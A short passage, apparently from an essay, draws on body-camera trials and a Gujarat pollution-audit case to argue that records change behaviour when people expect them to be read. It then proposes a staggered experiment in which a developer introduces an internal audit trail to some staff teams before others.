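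Research on police body cameras offers a rough guide, since cameras also record conduct that officials can review later. An early trial in Rialto, California, found a large fall in the use of force. A much larger trial in Washington, DC, randomly assigned cameras among 2,224 officers and found no detectable effect on force or complaints. In Gujarat, by contrast, the pollution reports went to a regulator that could close a factory. The settings differ in many ways, but the results are consistent with people responding to a record when they expect someone to use it.

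A developer could test this by introducing its audit trail in some teams several months before others, then comparing how many risk waivers run past their expiry date and how long staff take to escalate an alert in each group. To separate the effect of keeping a record from the effect of expecting someone to read it, the developer could tell half of the teams that an outside auditor will read their entries every month.
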